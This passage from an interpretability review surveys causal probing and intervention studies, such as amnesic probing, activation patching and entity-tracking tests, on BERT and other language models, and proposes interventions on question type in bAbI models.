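Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how well it could still predict words. They worked in rounds. First, they trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as whether a word begins a phrase. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the researchers removed the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along it. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the new vector is

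$$h' = h - (w^{\top}h)\,w, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w^{\top}h' = 0$$

The old probe now gives the same output for every word, but a new probe may still decode the property from another direction. So they kept training new probes and removing their directions until a new probe did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

Removing anything from a hidden state might make predictions worse, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table compares the two kinds of removal. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. (The score is high because BERT could see the words it had to predict.)

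| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
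| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode the starts and ends of phrases well, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after the researchers removed this information. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word prediction after removal was about 0.09 ($p = 0.87$). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the phrase results alone show that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the information. These results apply only to removal after the last of BERT's 12 layers. When the researchers masked the words and removed phrase information from the middle layers, predictions got somewhat worse.

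The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's hidden states, leaving only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had evidently removed other information too.

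Each round removes one direction per label, so the number of labels matters in any similar test of question type. With Li and Roth's 6 broad classes, each round would remove 6 directions. With their 50 fine classes, 15 rounds would remove 750 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and we would learn very little from the test.

The method also removes only information that a linear probe can decode. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech labels from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still decode them, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The later layers must have recovered the labels from information that the linear probes could not detect.

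### Editing the contents of a beaker

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) combined probing with an intervention, using texts much closer to bAbI. In one dataset, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of seven beakers in a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix. The other dataset came from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games in which a player opens doors and moves objects. They fine-tuned two language models, T5 and BART, to predict how each text continues, then froze the models and trained linear probes to predict the current state of each beaker or object.

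For each beaker, the probe received only the vectors of the words that describe its initial contents. In the encoders of T5 and BART, a word's vector can draw on later text, so these vectors can reflect what happened to the beaker afterwards. With T5, the probe got the contents of 75.5% of beakers exactly right, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. On TextWorld, it was right about 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects. It got every fact right in 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld texts.

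To test whether the models used these vectors, Li, Nye and Andreas edited them in four steps:

1. They ran the model on a text that ends with an instruction to drain the first beaker.
2. They ran it on a text with the same initial contents that ends with an instruction to drain the second beaker.
3. They took the vectors from the first run and replaced those describing the second beaker with the ones from the second run.
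4. They had the model write the next instruction from this mixture.

No real text produced the mixture, but if the vectors encode the beakers' contents, it represents both beakers as empty. An instruction to pour from either would make no sense. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated from the mixture were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the two unmixed runs. The figures for BART were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

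### Guessing a state without tracking it

Kim and Schuster (2023) objected in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* that most of these states can be guessed without following the text. In their example, the first beaker has 1 unit of green liquid, the second has 2 units of red and the third has 3 units of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into the first one and mix.

| Beaker | Final contents | What is enough to get them right |
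|---|---|---|
| First | 4 brown | identifying the poured beaker, adding the amounts, knowing that green and red make brown |
| Second | 2 red | copying the initial description |
| Third | empty | noticing that it was emptied, whatever it held before |

In Alchemy, 62.7% of the beaker states in the test were the same as at the start, and another 24.9% were empty after starting with liquid. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the initial contents with later changes. Kim and Schuster found that the probe was right 86.8% of the time on the first two groups and 3.1% of the time on the third. TextWorld has a similar weakness because some facts are the same in every game, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading about the player's actions, was right 88.5% of the time.

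They raised the same objection to the intervention. Every edit came from an instruction to drain a beaker completely, so the replaced vectors may have encoded only the presence of the word "drain" and nothing about amounts or colours. Testing whether the vectors encoded more than that would require edits whose result depends on what the beaker held before, such as pouring 1 unit out of 3.

Part of the original claim still holds. Replacing the vectors changed what T5 and BART wrote, so the models used something in them. What they used was also tied to a particular beaker. After an instruction to drain the first beaker, 93.0% of T5's next instructions were consistent with the first beaker being empty, but only 40.8% were consistent with the second being empty. Moving the second beaker's vectors raised the 40.8% to 84.5%. A general reaction to "drain" anywhere in the text would not explain this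 difference. The models therefore linked an instruction to the right beaker and used that link, which is a modest form of tracking.

The experiments don't establish whether the models can combine several changes. The 3.1% score could also reflect difficulty with arithmetic or with how colours mix, since the hard cases require both. Kim and Schuster left open whether the low score came from the set-up or from a real lack of tracking.

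### Moving objects between boxes

Their own test avoids these complications. Each text describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, then up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". No operation simply empties a box, and the names of the objects give no hint of where they will end up. Kim and Schuster also made sure that no arrangement in the test data had the same number of objects in each box as one in the training data, so that a model could not fill new names into a memorised answer.

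*Entity Tracking in Language Models* reports accuracy separately for boxes whose contents changed and boxes whose contents stayed the same. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, did well on the unchanged boxes but got almost none of the changed ones right, because it mostly repeated the initial description. A single average would have hidden this difference. One of the GPT-3.5 models still gave the exact contents in more than 25% of cases after seven operations on the same box. After fine-tuning on the task, ordinary T5 was nearly perfect on new texts in the same format, but its accuracy fell substantially when the test wording differed from the training data.

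A templated test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that language models track entities far better in naturalistic narratives than earlier work with numbered boxes suggested. Some failures on the box test may therefore come from its artificial format.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

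In the box test, researchers can only see a model's answers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models trained on an even simpler task. The models read a sequence of rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the resulting order after each one. The main intervention was activation patching. The researchers ran a model on a clean sequence and on a corrupted one with a different first step, then copied some hidden states from the clean run into the corrupted run. They measured how far this restored the clean answer:

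$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here LD is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A score of 0 means the copied states made no difference, and 1 means they fully restored the clean answer.

The results fitted two methods, neither of which follows the objects one step at a time:

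- **Combining stretches:** Each layer merges neighbouring stretches of the sequence, so the stretches double in length from layer to layer. Three layers are enough to combine eight rearrangements.
- **Parity first:** The model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. With three objects there are six possible orders, and parity rules out three of them. The model then combines stretches to choose among the other three.

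Models that used parity generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a model learned. Training on parity beforehand also switched pre-trained models from the first method to the second. Two models with the same architecture and templated data can therefore solve a task differently, so an intervention on one bAbI model might not reveal how another works.

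In several models that combined stretches, a linear probe could not decode parity at any layer, even though the models gave the correct order, which determines the parity. The probe missed information that the models' answers imply, and a probe could miss question type in the bAbI model in the same way. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either method for situations described in ordinary language.

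### Retrieval by position

The football story requires binding, which means linking John to the playground so that the model can later find one from the other. Earlier studies concluded that language models do this by position. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model would find pie in the second clause and then return the person from that clause.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with pairs of texts on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one pair, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the hidden state of the last token from the second text into the run on the original, just before the layers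 where the model retrieves the answer. The new answer indicates what the copied state contained:

| Information in the copied state | Answer on the original text |
|---|---|
| the position of the clause (second) | jam |
| the name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

If the copied state had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

In lists of 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from clauses near the right one, as if the model tracked position only roughly. The name and the pointer had more influence there. To check that the pointer wasn't just the answer itself, the researchers copied the state from a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. This did not make the model answer "cod", but copying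 the state from one layer higher did. The state at the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer that worked only if the word it pointed to was in the text.

They then built a simple formula for the score $Y_i$ of the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses picked out by the position, the name and the pointer, and the weights $w$ are fitted to the model's behaviour. The first term is a bell curve that spreads the positional signal over neighbouring clauses. Its width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$ and is greatest in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored about 0.95 when its predictions were compared with those of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Position alone scored 0.44, which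 is lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every clause the same probability.

The mechanism that researchers find depends on how many entities the templates contain. The evidence for position was strong in studies with two or three pairs and weaker in studies with seven. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), for instance, used texts with seven boxes whose contents never change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also added filler sentences between the clauses. With a lot of filler, the name had less influence, and the positional signal became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

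Retrieval by position should work fairly well in bAbI's shorter stories, so an intervention on them might find only this mechanism and miss the others that longer stories require. bAbI also adds a difficulty that is absent from the texts of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, where every name appears in only one clause. John may move several times in a bAbI story, and the model has to choose his latest location.

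### Retrieval when the contents change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied such changes with Kim and Schuster's boxes. They first probed CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on code, at the last token before its answer. One set of probes was trained to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether an object was in the box the question asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%) and the second nearly 90% (chance is about 50%).

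Tang and colleagues concluded that the model collects the relevant facts once the text indicates which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. The probes also gave no sign that it works through the changes to that box in order from layer to layer. These findings may not carry over to BERT on bAbI. CodeLlama can use only earlier text when it processes a word, so it processes the story without access to the question that follows. BERT receives the two together, and its vectors for the story can depend on the question from the first layer onwards.

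Interventions showed that when an operation puts an object into a box, the model retrieves it much as it retrieves an object from the initial description, through the same positional signal. The model handles removal more crudely, by marking the object with a tag that suppresses its name throughout the text, whichever box the question is about. This should cause errors if, for example, somebody removes a jar from Box 2 and later puts it into Box 5. Tang and colleagues confirmed several kinds of failure expected from the tag, and cancelling the tag partly corrected them. Existing tests had missed these failures, so a model can pass a templated test with a rule that fails on a slightly different story.

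### Side effects and other inputs

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that it is often impossible to ensure that an intervention changes only the intended property. Erasing grammatical relations from BERT, for example, can cause serious unintended changes. Replacing a property may do less collateral damage than erasing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) alters vectors so that linear probes decode a chosen class from them, which leaves the model with a value for the property instead of none. But properties correlated with the target can still change with it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes a way to evaluate such methods and applies it to BERT on subject-verb agreement, a much simpler setting than a bAbI story.

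Even a precise intervention shows only that a model uses a representation on the inputs tested. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an edit that shifted a model's answers to some questions about chakras one way with no earlier conversation and the opposite way after a long one. If editing the representation of John's location changes a model's answers to bAbI questions, the model uses that representation on bAbI stories, but it might work out where people are differently in a news article.

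### Question type in a bAbI model

Nobody seems to have published an intervention on question type in a model trained on bAbI, although a small experiment could easily have gone unnoticed. *Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) has the closest test. It uses COPA, a dataset that asks for either the more plausible cause or the more plausible effect of an event. The order of the event and a possible answer in the input normally indicates whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. The researchers randomized this order, so it was wrong about half the time. A model that still did well must have been ignoring the question type. The test changes the input and doesn't intervene directly on the hidden states, so it can show whether a model depends on question type but not where the model represents it.

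An intervention on bAbI could use tasks 2 and 8, which ask "where" and "what" questions about similar stories. In a BERT model trained on all 20 tasks, a researcher could replace the "where" information in a question's vectors with "what" information. If the model then answered with an object instead of a place, it would be using the question type. In a model trained only on task 1, where the question type never varies, erasing the question-type information should do no more harm than erasing random directions.

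Neither result would show whether the model does the reasoning. The Emily story, in which Emily the wolf is afraid of cats and the mice are afraid of sheep, allows a more direct test. A researcher could run BERT on a version in which Emily is a mouse, then copy only the vectors for the word "Emily" from a middle layer into the original run. If the answer changed from "cats" to "sheep", BERT would have linked Emily to her species by that layer and used the link to answer, which the supporting-fact probe cannot establish. If the answer stayed "cats", BERT might still be using her species, but from the vector for "wolf". The researcher could test this by also replacing that vector with the one for "mouse".
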